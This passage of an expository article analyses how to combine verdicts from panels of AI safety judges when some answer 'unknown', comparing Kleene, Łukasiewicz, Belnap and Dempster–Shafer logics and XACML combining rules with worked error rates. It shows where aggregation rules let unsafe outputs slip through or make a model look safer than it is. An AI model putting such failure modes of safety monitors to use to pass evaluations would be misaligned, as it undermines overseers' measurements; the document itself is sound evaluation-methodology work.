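| Safe | Strong OR | 0.143 | 0.128 | 0.729 |
| Safe | Strong AND | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.999 |
| Safe | Weak OR | 0.128 | 0.143 | 0.729 |
| Safe | Weak AND | 0.0001 | 0.143 | 0.857 |

The weak tables leave 48.8% of unsafe outputs and 14.3% of safe ones unknown under either rule, while a single judge leaves 20% and 5% unknown, respectively. With the weak tables, adding judges makes the panel less likely to reach a verdict. Strong OR leaves only 2.6% of unsafe outputs unknown, because another judge usually flags them.

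Strong OR also turns an "unknown" from evidence that an output is unsafe into evidence that it is safe. A single judge in this panel answers "unknown" four times as often on unsafe outputs as on safe ones. Under strong OR, the panel does so about five times as often on safe outputs, because on unsafe ones another judge has usually answered "unsafe". Under strong AND, the panel answers "unknown" with probability 0.386 on unsafe outputs and 0.0009 on safe ones. If 5% of the tested outputs are unsafe and an evaluator sends the unknowns to human readers, about 17% of the outputs they receive from a single judge would be unsafe, compared with 1% under strong OR and 96% under strong AND.

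The size of the panel matters too. On truly unsafe outputs, the share left unknown changes as follows:

| Judges | Strong OR | Strong AND | Weak tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 32.0% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 38.6% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 42.2% | 67.2% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 32.0% | 89.3% |

Under strong AND, the share peaks at five judges and then falls, because with more judges, at least one is more likely to wrongly answer "safe" and settle the verdict. With ten judges, the panel classifies 65% of unsafe outputs as safe, so the lower share is not an improvement.

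All these figures depend on the judges being independent. If the three judges always returned the same verdict, every rule in the table would leave 20% of unsafe outputs unknown, just as a single judge does. Judges on a real panel often fail together, for instance when the transcript is cut off for all of them, so strong OR would probably leave more than 2.6% of unsafe outputs unknown.

### When propositions are linked

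The main objection to Kleene's logic is that it makes "*p* or not *p*" unknown when *p* is unknown, even though the sentence seems true whichever way *p* turns out. If *p* has the value ½, so does "not *p*", and OR takes the larger of the two values, which is ½. The tables use only the values of the two parts, so they can't reflect the fact that one is the denial of the other. For the same reason, Kleene's logic has no tautologies, meaning formulas that are true whatever the values of their parts. *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox* (2017) considers this unacceptable in a logic of vague terms.

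The problem also affects simplifications that programmers take for granted. In two-valued logic, "*Q* and (*R* or not *R*)" is equivalent to *Q*. *Introduction to Metamathematics* gives this as an equivalence that fails with three values, because when *Q* is true and *R* is undefined, the longer expression is undefined but *Q* alone is true. Someone might write a panel's rule as "judge 1 says unsafe, and judge 2 says unsafe or safe" to confirm that judge 2 has answered. The added clause has no effect when both verdicts are definite, but if judge 1 says unsafe and judge 2 says unknown, the rule gives unknown under Kleene's tables instead of unsafe.

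The usual reply to the objection is supervaluation, a method from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1966). It applies the filling-in procedure to the whole formula and gives every occurrence of the same proposition the same value. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) defines it using completions, which keep every settled value and give each open proposition a definite one. A formula is "supertrue" if it is true in every completion and "superfalse" if it is false in every completion. "*P* or not *p*" is true in both completions of an unknown *p*, so it is supertrue. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) describes how the philosopher Saul Kripke built a theory of truth on the strong tables and suggested supervaluation as a remedy for the many "penumbral" truths they miss (those that hold only because of logical links between sentences).

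No truth table can reproduce supervaluation. In an example from Smith, *p* and *q* are both unknown, and so is "*p* and *q*". "Not *p*" is also unknown, but "*p* and not *p*" is false. A program therefore has to examine the completions themselves. There are 2ᵏ of them for *k* unknowns, so at most eight for three judges.

Kleene's tables and supervaluation give the same result for the plain OR and AND rules, and for any other rule that uses only AND and OR, however often it repeats a judge. In such a rule, changing a verdict from safe to unsafe can never change the result from unsafe to safe. All completions therefore agree if the completion that fills in every unknown as safe gives the same result as the one that fills in every unknown as unsafe. Taking minimums and maximums gives the same answer as this comparison. The two methods can differ only if a rule uses the same proposition both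 with and without negation.

Rules like that do occur when harm depends on who is asking. Suppose that a policy has separate standards for minors and adults. One judge applies the standard for minors, another applies the standard for adults, and a classifier estimates the user's age. The output is unsafe if

(the user is a minor AND the first judge says unsafe) OR (the user is NOT a minor AND the second judge says unsafe).

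If the classifier can't tell the user's age and both judges say "unsafe", each bracket has the value ½, so Kleene's tables return "unknown". But the output breaks the policy whatever the user's age, so supervaluation returns "unsafe". If both judges say "safe", each bracket is 0 and the tables correctly return "safe". Because the tables lose only the "unsafe" verdicts that both judges agree on, a model could look safer than it is if the evaluator later drops the unknowns. One remedy is to add a third bracket, "OR (both judges say unsafe)", which is redundant in two-valued logic but makes Kleene's tables return "unsafe" when both judges do.

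Critics of supervaluation deny that "*p* or not *p*" is true when *p* is unsettled. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) illustrates the dispute with a king who is a borderline case of baldness. For the critics, "the king is bald or not bald" is not true when neither half of it is. They hold that the value of a compound should follow from the values of its parts, as in Kleene's logic.

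List and colleagues show what each side gives up. They study ways of combining several perspectives, each of which calls every sentence true or false, into one overall assessment. They prove that supervaluation is the only method that meets five conditions:

- It works for every possible set of perspectives.
- It counts as true whatever follows from the sentences it counts as true.
- If the perspectives agree about everything, it adopts their shared view.
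- Its verdict on a sentence depends only on what the perspectives say about that sentence.
- Every perspective can make a difference in some case.

Kleene's logic fails the fourth condition. It evaluates the simplest sentences by unanimity among the perspectives and then calculates the compounds from those results, regardless of how the compounds themselves come out under each perspective. Someone who thinks compounds ought to work this way will reject the condition, so the theorem identifies the point of disagreement but does not settle it.

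Supervaluation is clearly right when the unknown is a fact such as the user's age, because the user either is or isn't a minor and the evaluator just lacks the information. The critics have a better case when the policy draws no line, for instance if it has separate standards for medical and non-medical advice and a response falls between the two. Even then, supervaluation seems the better choice for an evaluator, because a response that breaks both standards breaks the policy wherever its writers later draw the line.

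### What a final "unknown" counts as

A panel can still end with the value ½, but a published unsafe rate needs a yes or a no for each output. Logicians face the same choice when they define a valid argument, and they make it by picking "designated" values, which count as true. Kleene's logic designates only 1, while the logic of paradox, which the philosopher Graham Priest advanced in 1979, designates both 1 and ½. The two logics have identical tables for NOT, AND and OR. According to *Finite Based Contraction and Expansion via Models* (2023), the main difference between them is whether an unknown formula counts as satisfied.

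Priest read the third value as "both true and false" to handle sentences such as "this sentence is false". That reading doesn't naturally describe a judge that crashed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reading of the same logic, in which ½ means "neither true nor false" and an argument is valid if true or unsettled premises never lead to a false conclusion. In a safety test, this means accepting "the output is unsafe" unless the panel has ruled it out.

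In the logic of paradox, which designates ½, "*p* or not *p*" always counts as true. But when *p* is unknown, "*p* and not *p*" also counts as true, so an output would count as both unsafe and not unsafe. Some ordinary inferences also fail. Suppose an evaluator reasons, "judge 1 or judge 2 found the output unsafe, and judge 1 did not, so judge 2 did." If judge 1 returned "unknown" and judge 2 returned "safe", both premises have the value ½ and count as true, but the conclusion has the value 0. The inference is valid in Kleene's logic because neither premise counts as true in this case.

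Naming the logic doesn't by itself tell a reader how an evaluator treated unknowns, because the treatment also depends on the designated values and the proposition being judged. If only 1 is designated, an unknown doesn't count as true. An output with an unknown result therefore passes when the proposition is "the output is unsafe" and fails when it is "the output is safe".

Software can make this choice without the evaluator noticing. The database language SQL uses Kleene's tables for comparisons with missing values. A query that selects unsafe outputs returns only the rows where the condition is true, so it leaves out the unknowns along with the safe outputs. A constraint on new data rejects a row only if the condition is false, so unknowns pass.

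Bochvar's logic can make the choice explicit by distinguishing a proposition *A* from the "external" statement that *A* is valid, which is false when *A* is meaningless. "The panel has found the output unsafe" and "the panel has found the output safe" are external statements, and both are false when the panel's verdict is ½. If an evaluator publishes the share of outputs for which each statement is true, readers can also calculate the share that is unsettled.

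On the example panel, counting ½ as unsafe, as well as 1, only slightly raises the share of unsafe outputs that the OR rule catches, from 97.3% to 99.9%. It also raises the rule's false alarms from 14.3% to 27.1% of safe outputs. Under AND, the share of unsafe outputs caught more than doubles, from 34.3% to 72.9%, while false alarms stay at or below 0.1%.

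## Łukasiewicz's logic: counting "unknown" as one half

In June 1920, 18 years before Kleene published his tables, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz introduced a third truth value in two talks in Lwów. He wrote it as ½ and called it "the possible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jan Łukasiewicz*, he wanted to defend free will against the view that the future is already fixed. His best-known example, from a 1930 paper, is a prediction that he would be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of the following year. He reasoned that if the prediction were already true, he would have to be there, and if it were already false, he could not be. So if his presence is still undecided, the prediction must be neither true nor false.

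A safety judge's "unknown" is usually about a fact that is already settled. The output exists by the time the judge reads it, so it either contains, say, a working recipe for a poison or it doesn't, and another judge may answer correctly. By contrast, nobody could check Łukasiewicz's prediction in advance, even with complete knowledge of the present. The nearest equivalent in safety testing is a gap in the policy that its writers haven't closed yet.

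Łukasiewicz also hoped to build a logic of possibility, in which "possibly *p*" is true when *p* has the value 1 or ½. "The output is possibly unsafe" would then hold unless the panel had cleared the output. The Open Logic Project's *Łukasiewicz logic* points out that when *p* is unsettled, "*p* and not *p*" has the value ½ and so counts as possible, although it can never turn out true. Almost all logicians have rejected this use of the third value, but they still use the tables.

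### The difference is in "if"

Łukasiewicz's NOT, AND and OR are the same as Kleene's, so everything Kleene's tables imply for a panel under the OR or AND rule also holds here. The two logics differ in implication:

- For Kleene, "if *x* then *y*" means "not *x*, or *y*", which has the value max(1 − *x*, *y*).
- For Łukasiewicz, it has the value min(1, 1 − *x* + *y*).

As Smith explains, Łukasiewicz's implication is completely true if *y* is at least as true as *x*. Otherwise it falls short of 1 by the difference between them. With three values, the two formulas disagree in one case:

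| *x* | *y* | Kleene | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 0 | any value | 1 | 1 |
| any value | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Open Logic Project notes that Łukasiewicz's reasoning about the future favors ½ for an implication between two open statements, because it could still turn out true or false. But then "if *p* then *p*" would not always be true. Łukasiewicz was willing to give up "*p* or not *p*" but not this, so he stipulated the value 1. Kachi (1996), in *Was Łukasiewicz Wrong?*, considers the choice a mistake, given what Łukasiewicz wanted the logic for, and shows that replacing his implication with "not *x*, or *y*" turns the logic into Kleene's.

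The right version for a safety test depends on how the evaluator uses the implication. Suppose a rubric says "if the output gives instructions, it is unsafe", and a judge answers the two halves separately. The evaluator could use this clause to check whether the judge followed the rubric. A judge that says the output gives instructions but is not unsafe has broken the clause, and both logics return 0. If the judge crashes, both answers are unknown and Łukasiewicz's implication returns 1, so the crashed judge passes the check for this clause and every other "if" clause in the rubric. Kleene's ½ is better here, because the judge might have broken the clause if it had answered.

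The clause can also serve as a premise that the policy's writers have declared true. Nothing can then give instructions without being unsafe, so the case raised in the argument for Kleene's implication can't arise. Łukasiewicz's implication allows the clause to be true while both halves are unknown. It only requires "unsafe" to have at least as high a value as "gives instructions", so the evaluator can't clear an output while it is unknown whether the output gives instructions. Kleene's implication is too strict here, because when "gives instructions" is unknown, the clause has the value 1 only if the output is definitely unsafe. Neither formula works for both uses, because each depends only on the values of the two halves and not on the connection between them.

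### Two unknowns that make a definite verdict

Modern versions of Łukasiewicz's logic include a second AND and OR:

- Strong AND is max(0, *x* + *y* − 1).
- Strong OR is min(1, *x* + *y*).

Below, "strong" refers only to Łukasiewicz's second pair, not to Kleene's strong tables, and plain AND and OR are the minimum and maximum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that strong OR adds the two degrees of truth and strong AND adds the two degrees of falsity, with each sum capped at 1. Łukasiewicz's implication is the strong OR of "not *x*" and *y*, so its disputed value also comes from adding two halves.

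| Two verdicts | OR | Strong OR | AND | Strong AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown, safe | unknown | unknown | safe | safe |
| unknown, unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unknown | unknown |
| unknown, unknown | unknown | **unsafe** | unknown | **safe** |

If a server outage stops both judges, strong OR returns "unsafe" and strong AND returns "safe", although neither judge has read the output. Unlike definite verdicts from Kleene's tables, these verdicts can change once the judges answer. If the evaluator reruns both judges and both answer "safe", the strong OR verdict changes from "unsafe" to "safe".

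On a larger panel, strong OR returns "unsafe" if any judge does or if at least two answer "unknown". It returns "unknown" only if one judge is unsure and all the others say "safe". Strong AND returns "safe" if any judge does or if at least two answer "unknown". For *n* independent judges with probabilities *u*, *k* and *s* of answering "unsafe", "unknown" and "safe":

| Rule | Unsafe | Unknown | Safe |
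|---|---|---|---|
| Strong OR | 1 − *s*ⁿ − *nks*ⁿ⁻¹ | *nks*ⁿ⁻¹ | *s*ⁿ |
| Strong AND | *u*ⁿ | *nku*ⁿ⁻¹ | 1 − *u*ⁿ − *nku*ⁿ⁻¹ |

The example panel gives these results:

| True state | Rule | Unsafe | Unknown | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Strong OR | 99.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Unsafe | Strong AND | 34.3% | 29.4% | 36.3% |
| Safe | Strong OR | 15.0% | 12.2% | 72.9% |
| Safe | Strong AND | 0.01% | 0.04% | 99.95% |

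Compared with plain OR, strong OR flags another 2.0% of unsafe outputs and another 0.7% of safe ones. But most tests contain far more safe outputs than unsafe ones, and if 5% of outputs are unsafe, only about 13% of the additional flagged outputs are truly unsafe. Strong AND is worse because it raises misses from 27.1% to 36.3% of unsafe outputs. At that same 5% rate, about 91% of the outputs it moves from "unknown" to "safe" are truly unsafe.

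These verdicts depend on the exact number assigned to "unknown". If that number is 0.3 instead of one half, two unknowns under strong OR add up to 0.6, which is no longer a definite "unsafe". Plain AND and OR use only the order of the values, so they give the same verdicts whether "unknown" is 0.3 or 0.9. Anyone who uses the strong pair therefore needs a reason for choosing one half.

### Degrees, and whether they are probabilities

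In 1922 Łukasiewicz extended his formulas to any number between 0 and 1, anticipating what logicians later called fuzzy logic. He wrote in 1930 that only two systems had philosophical significance, the one with three values, for possibility without degrees, and the one with infinitely many, which he preferred. Because the extended formulas accept any number between 0 and 1, they can take a judge's score directly. If three judges each give a score of 0.4, plain OR returns 0.4 but strong OR returns 1, "definitely unsafe", although every score was closer to "safe".

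It is tempting to read such numbers as probabilities, and ½ as a fifty-fifty chance. But the probability of a compound statement depends on how its parts are related. Suppose two judges have crashed, and each had a 50% chance of answering "unsafe":

| If the two judges would have | Both answer "unsafe" | At least one does | Matching formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| always agreed | 50% | 50% | plain AND and OR |
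| answered independently | 25% | 75% | *xy* and *x* + *y* − *xy* |
| always disagreed | 0% | 100% | strong AND and OR |

No formula that uses only the two 50% figures can be right in all three cases. For any two probabilities, the chance that both judges answer "unsafe" can range from strong AND to plain AND, and the chance that at least one does can range from plain OR to strong OR. Two judges that read the same output will usually agree more often than chance. The strong pair assumes that they disagree as much as possible, so it is the less plausible estimate of probability.

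The logician Alfred Tarski published a short article on probability and many-valued logic in 1935. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Łukasiewicz must have known after this that truth values can't simply be treated as probabilities. If *p* is "it will rain in Dublin tomorrow", then "*p* and not *p*" has a probability of 0 however likely rain is, but plain AND gives ½ when *p* is ½. Strong AND gives the correct 0 in this case, because *p* and "not *p*" always have opposite truth values, but it also gives 0 for "*p* and *p*", which should be ½.

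Even for a single judge, "unknown" rarely means a 50% chance of harm. In the example panel, the share of a judge's unknowns that are unsafe is 50% only when the base rate is 20%. At a base rate of 30%, it is 63%.

### When harm comes in degrees

The best case for ½ as a truth value is that some properties come in degrees. *Borderline vs. Unknown* (Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry, 2014) gives the example of two men. Paul is borderline tall, and measuring him again won't change that. George is either single or not, but nobody has told us which. A table can record both facts as ½, but the value describes Paul's height in one case and our ignorance about George in the other. The objection to giving "*p* or not *p*" the value ½ therefore applies to George. For borderline tallness, ½ is at least defensible, although supervaluationists dispute that too.

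*Degrees of truth, Ill-Known sets and contradiction* concludes that ignorance cannot be an additional truth value, and *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* attributes the difficulty to confusing truth values with states of information. The objection matters little for plain AND and OR as panel rules, because they give the same result as trying every way to fill in the missing verdicts. It does apply to strong AND and strong OR. If two judges both answer "unknown", the OR rule gives "unsafe" for three of the four ways to fill in their verdicts, but strong OR returns "unsafe" as if it were certain.

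Adding can make sense when harm is graded. Suppose one half of an answer supplies half of what someone needs to build a weapon, and the other half supplies the rest. Each half has a degree of harm of 0.5, and strong OR correctly gives 1 for the whole answer. But if two judges each give the same partial answer a 0.5, they have measured the same harm twice, and the answer is still only half complete. Strong OR therefore suits contributions to a harm that don't overlap, but not repeated ratings of one output.

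An evaluator with graded scores also needs a separate mark for "unknown". If the five grades in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a grade of 3, which counted as harmful, would become 0.5. If a program also stored failed verdicts as 0.5, they would be indistinguishable from grades of 3.

### Averaging with "unknown" as 0.5

Counting "unknown" as 0.5 and taking an average assumes that half of the unknown outputs are unsafe. Suppose a judge never makes a mistake but crashes at random on 10% of outputs. If 5% of the outputs are unsafe, the average is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, nearly twice the true rate. On a harsher test where 80% are unsafe, the average is 77%. Crashes pull the reported rate towards 50%, so a judge that crashes more often can make a fairly safe model look worse and a very unsafe one look better.

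An evaluator can also average the verdicts on a single output and call the output unsafe if the result reaches a cutoff. This is closely related to strong OR, which for three judges returns "unsafe" exactly when the average is at least one third. A cutoff of 0.5 is stricter, but then the evaluator has to decide what to do with an average of exactly 0.5. On the example panel:

| Rule | Unsafe outputs flagged | Safe outputs flagged |
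|---|---|---|
| Average of at least ⅓ (strong OR) | 99.3% | 15.0% |
| Average of at least 0.5 | 96.0% | 2.1% |
| Average above 0.5 | 86.8% | 0.8% |

The last two rules differ only in whether the program uses "at least" or "more than", yet this changes the verdict on 9.2% of unsafe outputs. Most of these outputs received one "unsafe", one "safe" and one "unknown". The two definite verdicts cancel out, and counting the "unknown" as 0.5 puts the panel's score exactly at the cutoff.

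## Telling a silent panel from a divided one

If one judge answers "unsafe" and another answers "safe", their average is 0.5. If both answer "unknown", their average is also 0.5. An evaluator who keeps only the average, or who records "unknown" whenever the judges don't agree on a definite verdict, can't tell a divided panel from a silent one. Rerunning the judges or giving them more context may help when the panel is silent. When it is divided, someone can instead compare the two opposing assessments.

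The two cases can also differ in how likely the output is to be unsafe. Two judges from the example panel both answer "unknown" on 4% of unsafe outputs and 0.25% of safe ones. They split between "safe" and "unsafe" on 14% of unsafe outputs and 9% of safe ones. If 5% of the tested outputs are unsafe, about 46% of the silent cases are unsafe, compared with 8% of the divided ones. With other judges the difference could be smaller or reversed, but an evaluator can see it only by recording the two cases separately.

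### Four values instead of three

In the 1970s the American logicians Nuel Belnap and J. Michael Dunn developed a logic with four truth values. Belnap had in mind a computer that collects statements from several sources, some of which are silent on a question or contradict each other. The computer keeps separate records of whether any source has affirmed a proposition and whether any source has denied it. For the proposition "this output is unsafe", the four values are:

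| Value | Evidence for "unsafe"? | Evidence for "safe"? |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe | yes | no |
| safe | no | yes |
| neither | no | no |
| both | yes | yes |

*Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (Crampton and Williams, 2017) describes two ways to order these values. In the order of truth, "safe" is lowest, "unsafe" is highest, and "neither" and "both" lie between them, with no ranking between the two. In the order of information, "neither" is lowest, "both" is highest, and "safe" and "unsafe" lie between them.

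AND and OR use the order of truth. AND returns the highest value that is at or below both inputs, and OR returns the lowest value that is at or above both. Combining the yes-or-no records gives the same results. Under OR, the compound has evidence for "unsafe" if either part does, but evidence for "safe" only if both parts do. AND swaps these two conditions.

| AND | safe | neither | both | unsafe |
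|---|---|---|---|---|
| **safe** | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| **neither** | safe | neither | safe | neither |
| **both** | safe | safe | both | both |
| **unsafe** | safe | neither | both | unsafe |

| OR | safe | neither | both | unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **safe** | safe | neither | both | unsafe |
| **neither** | neither | neither | unsafe | unsafe |
| **both** | both | unsafe | both | unsafe |
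| **unsafe** | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

Removing the "both" rows and columns from these tables gives Kleene's strong tables, and removing the "neither" rows and columns gives the tables of the logic of paradox. ½ stands for the third value in each logic, so a reader of a three-valued record can't tell whether ½ means "neither" or "both".

The oddest entry is "neither" OR "both", which gives "unsafe". Suppose judge 1 crashes and judge 2 contradicts itself when asked twice. Judge 2 has supplied some evidence for "unsafe", but evidence for "safe" would have to come from both judges, and judge 1 has supplied none. If judge 1 then answers "safe" on a rerun, the result changes from "unsafe" to "both". A definite verdict in this logic therefore means only that there is no opposing evidence so far. Under Kleene's tables, a rerun can never change a definite verdict.

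### Pooling the evidence

AND and OR don't by themselves record disagreement. If one judge returns "unsafe" and the other returns "safe", OR gives an ordinary "unsafe" and AND gives an ordinary "safe". To preserve the disagreement, the evaluator has to pool the judges' evidence by taking the lowest value in the information order that contains everything they reported.

| Rule | unknown, unknown | unsafe, safe |
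|---|---|---|
| OR | unknown | unsafe |
| AND | unknown | safe |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Definite only if all judges agree | unknown | unknown |
| Pooled evidence | neither | both |

With all three judges of the example panel, pooling gives:

| True state | Unsafe | Safe | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 72.1% | 1.9% | 25.2% | 0.8% |
| Safe | 0.1% | 85.7% | 14.2% | 0.01% |

The main weakness of pooling is that "both" doesn't record how many judges are on each side. At a base rate of 5%, an output is unsafe 53% of the time when two judges say "unsafe" and one says "safe", but only 1% of the time when one says "unsafe" and two say "safe". Pooling returns "both" in either case. Larger panels make this worse, because a single stray verdict can produce "both". With ten such judges, 40% of safe outputs would get that value.

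### Asking one judge to verify and to refute

The four values can also describe a single judge. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. A claim the model can verify but not refute counts as true, and one it can refute but not verify counts as false. If the model can do both or neither, the judge abstains. The paper extends the team's 2025 paper on the same method, so the two are not independent evidence.

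The method was tested on factual answers rather than safety. The test used 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half the answers in each group were correct. Three large models and three smaller ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged each pair with three styles of prompt. For comparison, they also gave a plain true-or-false verdict. Accuracy is scored with macro-F1, which balances errors on correct and incorrect answers and equals 1 for a perfect judge.

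| Dataset | Models | F1, one question | F1, two questions | Coverage, two questions | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Large | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| GPQA | Small | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% | 29.9% | 19.7% |
| SimpleQA | Large | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% | 31.0% | 10.6% |
| SimpleQA | Small | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% | 30.1% | 20.0% |

The average gain is 0.062, but the score for two questions leaves out every item on which the judge abstained, while the score for one question includes them. The gain could therefore come entirely from dropping hard items. If the scores are simple accuracies, a large model with no extra skill would produce the GPQA result by scoring 0.70 on the answered items and 0.54 on the rest. The abstentions would still be a useful sign of difficulty, but the judge would be no better at the items it answers. The method also uses about twice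 as many tokens and takes 30 to 37 seconds per item instead of 11 to 13.

Whether a judge returns "both" or "neither" may depend more on the judge than on the claim. In one breakdown of the SimpleQA results, GPT models returned "both" on 59.0% of items and "neither" on 0.1%, while Claude models returned "both" on 19.6% and "neither" on 30.4%. Allen and colleagues interpret "both" as a real contradiction in what a model knows. But the two families differ so much on the same questions that some of the "both" results probably reflect a general tendency to agree to either request. An evaluator who used these labels to decide which outputs need more evidence would get very different lists from the two families.

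A judge that answers "neither" doesn't always lack knowledge. In the paper's example, a judge assessing the claim that America was discovered in 1492 mentions Indigenous peoples and Norse explorers, then answers that it can neither verify nor refute the claim. It has the relevant facts, but the meaning of "discovered" is unclear. The equivalent in a safety test is a gap in the policy.

The method has a separate value for a failed call, so a crash doesn't count as "cannot verify". Allen and colleagues never needed it, because all 14,400 calls returned a usable answer. They also connected a judge to a program that draws conclusions from stored medical facts and rules. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a single contradiction would make the program useless. Their program keeps contradictions local, so it could still reason about everything else after finding 92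 of them, including conclusions that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma.

### What a failed judge could have said

Software that controls access to files and services has combined verdicts with errors for many years. XACML, a standard from the industry consortium OASIS, lets an organization write several policies that apply to the same request. Each policy returns one of four results:

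- "Permit" or "Deny".
- "NotApplicable", if the policy doesn't cover the request.
- "Indeterminate", if an error prevents a decision.

A combining algorithm turns these results into one. The deny-overrides algorithm returns "Deny" if any policy does, so it corresponds to the OR rule for "unsafe".

In earlier versions of XACML, deny-overrides also turned any policy's "Indeterminate" into "Deny". OASIS's *Combining algorithm combining orders*, a 2008 message to the XACML committee, criticized this as insecure because errors could go unnoticed and an attacker could force a particular decision by causing one, for instance by interrupting the service that supplies information about users. It proposed what amounts to Kleene's filling-in procedure, with "NotApplicable" as a third option, so that the algorithm returns "Indeterminate" whenever the missing result might change the decision.

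Version 3.0, which OASIS (2013) published, goes further by recording what the failed policy could have returned:

- Indeterminate{D}: it could have returned "Deny" but not "Permit".
- Indeterminate{P}: it could have returned "Permit" but not "Deny".
- Indeterminate{DP}: it could have returned either.

The program can often work this out from how the policy is written. A rule written to permit access, for example, can never deny it. According to a message on the OASIS mailing list, Olav Bandmann, while formally analyzing XACML, suggested attaching such a set of potential results.

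Suppose policy A returns "Permit" and policy B fails with Indeterminate{D}. Deny-overrides then works through its steps in order:

1. Is there a "Deny"? No.
2. Is there an Indeterminate{DP}? No.
3. Is there an Indeterminate{D} together with a "Permit" or an Indeterminate{P}? Yes, so the result is Indeterminate{DP}.

This is right because a working policy B might have denied the request, or might not have applied, leaving A's "Permit" in force. If B fails with Indeterminate{P} instead, step 3 doesn't apply. Step 4 doesn't either, because there is no Indeterminate{D}, so step 5 returns A's "Permit". The algorithm can safely ignore this error because nothing B could have returned would have changed the decision.

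| Policy A | Policy B | Earlier versions | 2008 proposal | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Error, could only have denied | Deny | Indeterminate | Indeterminate{DP} |
| Permit | Error, could only have permitted | Deny | Indeterminate | Permit |

OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, keeps the three kinds of "Indeterminate" and the same steps but drops the older algorithms.

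Safety panels could use the same idea when a judge can give only one definite verdict. Suppose a panel pairs a guard model with a program that recognizes stock refusals. The program can only mark an output as safe or abstain. If it crashes and the guard model answers "safe", Kleene's OR returns "unknown". Deny-overrides would return "safe", because the missing verdict could not have been "unsafe". The method doesn't help when the judge is a general language model, which could have answered either way.

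Indeterminate{DP} also differs from Belnap's "both". It lists the possible values of one missing verdict, whereas "both" means that evidence for each side has arrived. XACML has no separate value for conflict, and its deny-overrides algorithm combines a "Permit" and a "Deny" into "Deny". Crampton and Williams point out that another XACML algorithm returns "Indeterminate" when two or more policies apply to a request, so the same label covers errors and overlapping policies. They contrast this with PBel, an access-control language built on Belnap's logic, which has a fourth value for conflicting decisions.

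### Splitting belief among safe, unsafe and "either"

Belnap's values record that evidence exists but not how strong it is. Dempster–Shafer theory, developed in the 1960s and 1970s, also records strength. Each judge divides a total belief of 1 among "unsafe", "safe" and "either", where "either" holds the share it can't assign to one side. A judge that crashed counts as 1 on "either", while a judge that found equally good evidence on both sides can put 0.5 on "unsafe" and 0.5 on "safe".

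Write *u*, *s* and *e* for a judge's belief in "unsafe", "safe" and "either". Dempster's rule multiplies every part of one judge's belief by every part of the other's. "Unsafe" from one judge and "either" from the other are compatible, so their product counts towards "unsafe". "Unsafe" and "safe" are incompatible, so the rule discards their products, whose total is the conflict *K*, and scales up the rest to make the total 1 again:

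*K* = *u*₁*s*₂ + *s*₁*u*₂

unsafe = (*u*₁*u*₂ + *u*₁*e*₂ + *e*₁*u*₂) / (1 − *K*)

safe = (*s*₁*s*₂ + *s*₁*e*₂ + *e*₁*s*₂) / (1 − *K*)

either = *e*₁*e*₂ / (1 − *K*)

Two judges that both lean towards "unsafe" might combine as follows, with *K* = 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.17:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Judge 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Products before scaling | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
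| Combined | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The combined belief in "unsafe" is at least 0.76, and it would rise to 0.87 if all the belief now assigned to "either" went to "unsafe". The width of this range measures the panel's ignorance.

If both judges are silent, the rule leaves all the belief on "either". If one judge puts 0.9 on "unsafe", the other puts 0.9 on "safe", and each leaves 0.1 on "either", the result is 0.47 for "unsafe", 0.47 for "safe" and 0.05 for "either". The rule therefore distinguishes a silent panel from a divided one. But a single judge that found balanced evidence could report the same three numbers, so the evaluator also needs to keep *K*, which is 0.81 here, as a record of the disagreement.

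Dempster's rule assumes that the judges' evidence is independent. If an evaluator enters judge 1's beliefs twice, as though they came from two judges, belief in "unsafe" rises from 0.60 to 0.82 without any new evidence. Judges built on the same language model could cause a milder version of this error.

### Zadeh's objection

Lotfi Zadeh showed in 1979 that Dempster's rule can give absurd results when the evidence conflicts strongly. In a well-known version of his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumor a 1% chance. A second doctor is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumor a 1% chance. Each doctor gives the other's main diagnosis no chance. The rule discards every combination of diagnoses except the one on which the doctors agree, so it gives a tumor a 100% chance, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

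Defenders reply that the conclusion is correct if both doctors are infallible about what they rule out. Nobody is infallible, so Shafer's remedy, called discounting, moves part of each source's belief to "either" to allow for error. Moving 10% of each doctor's belief this way lowers the combined belief in a tumor from 100% to about 1%, and meningitis and concussion get about 47% each.

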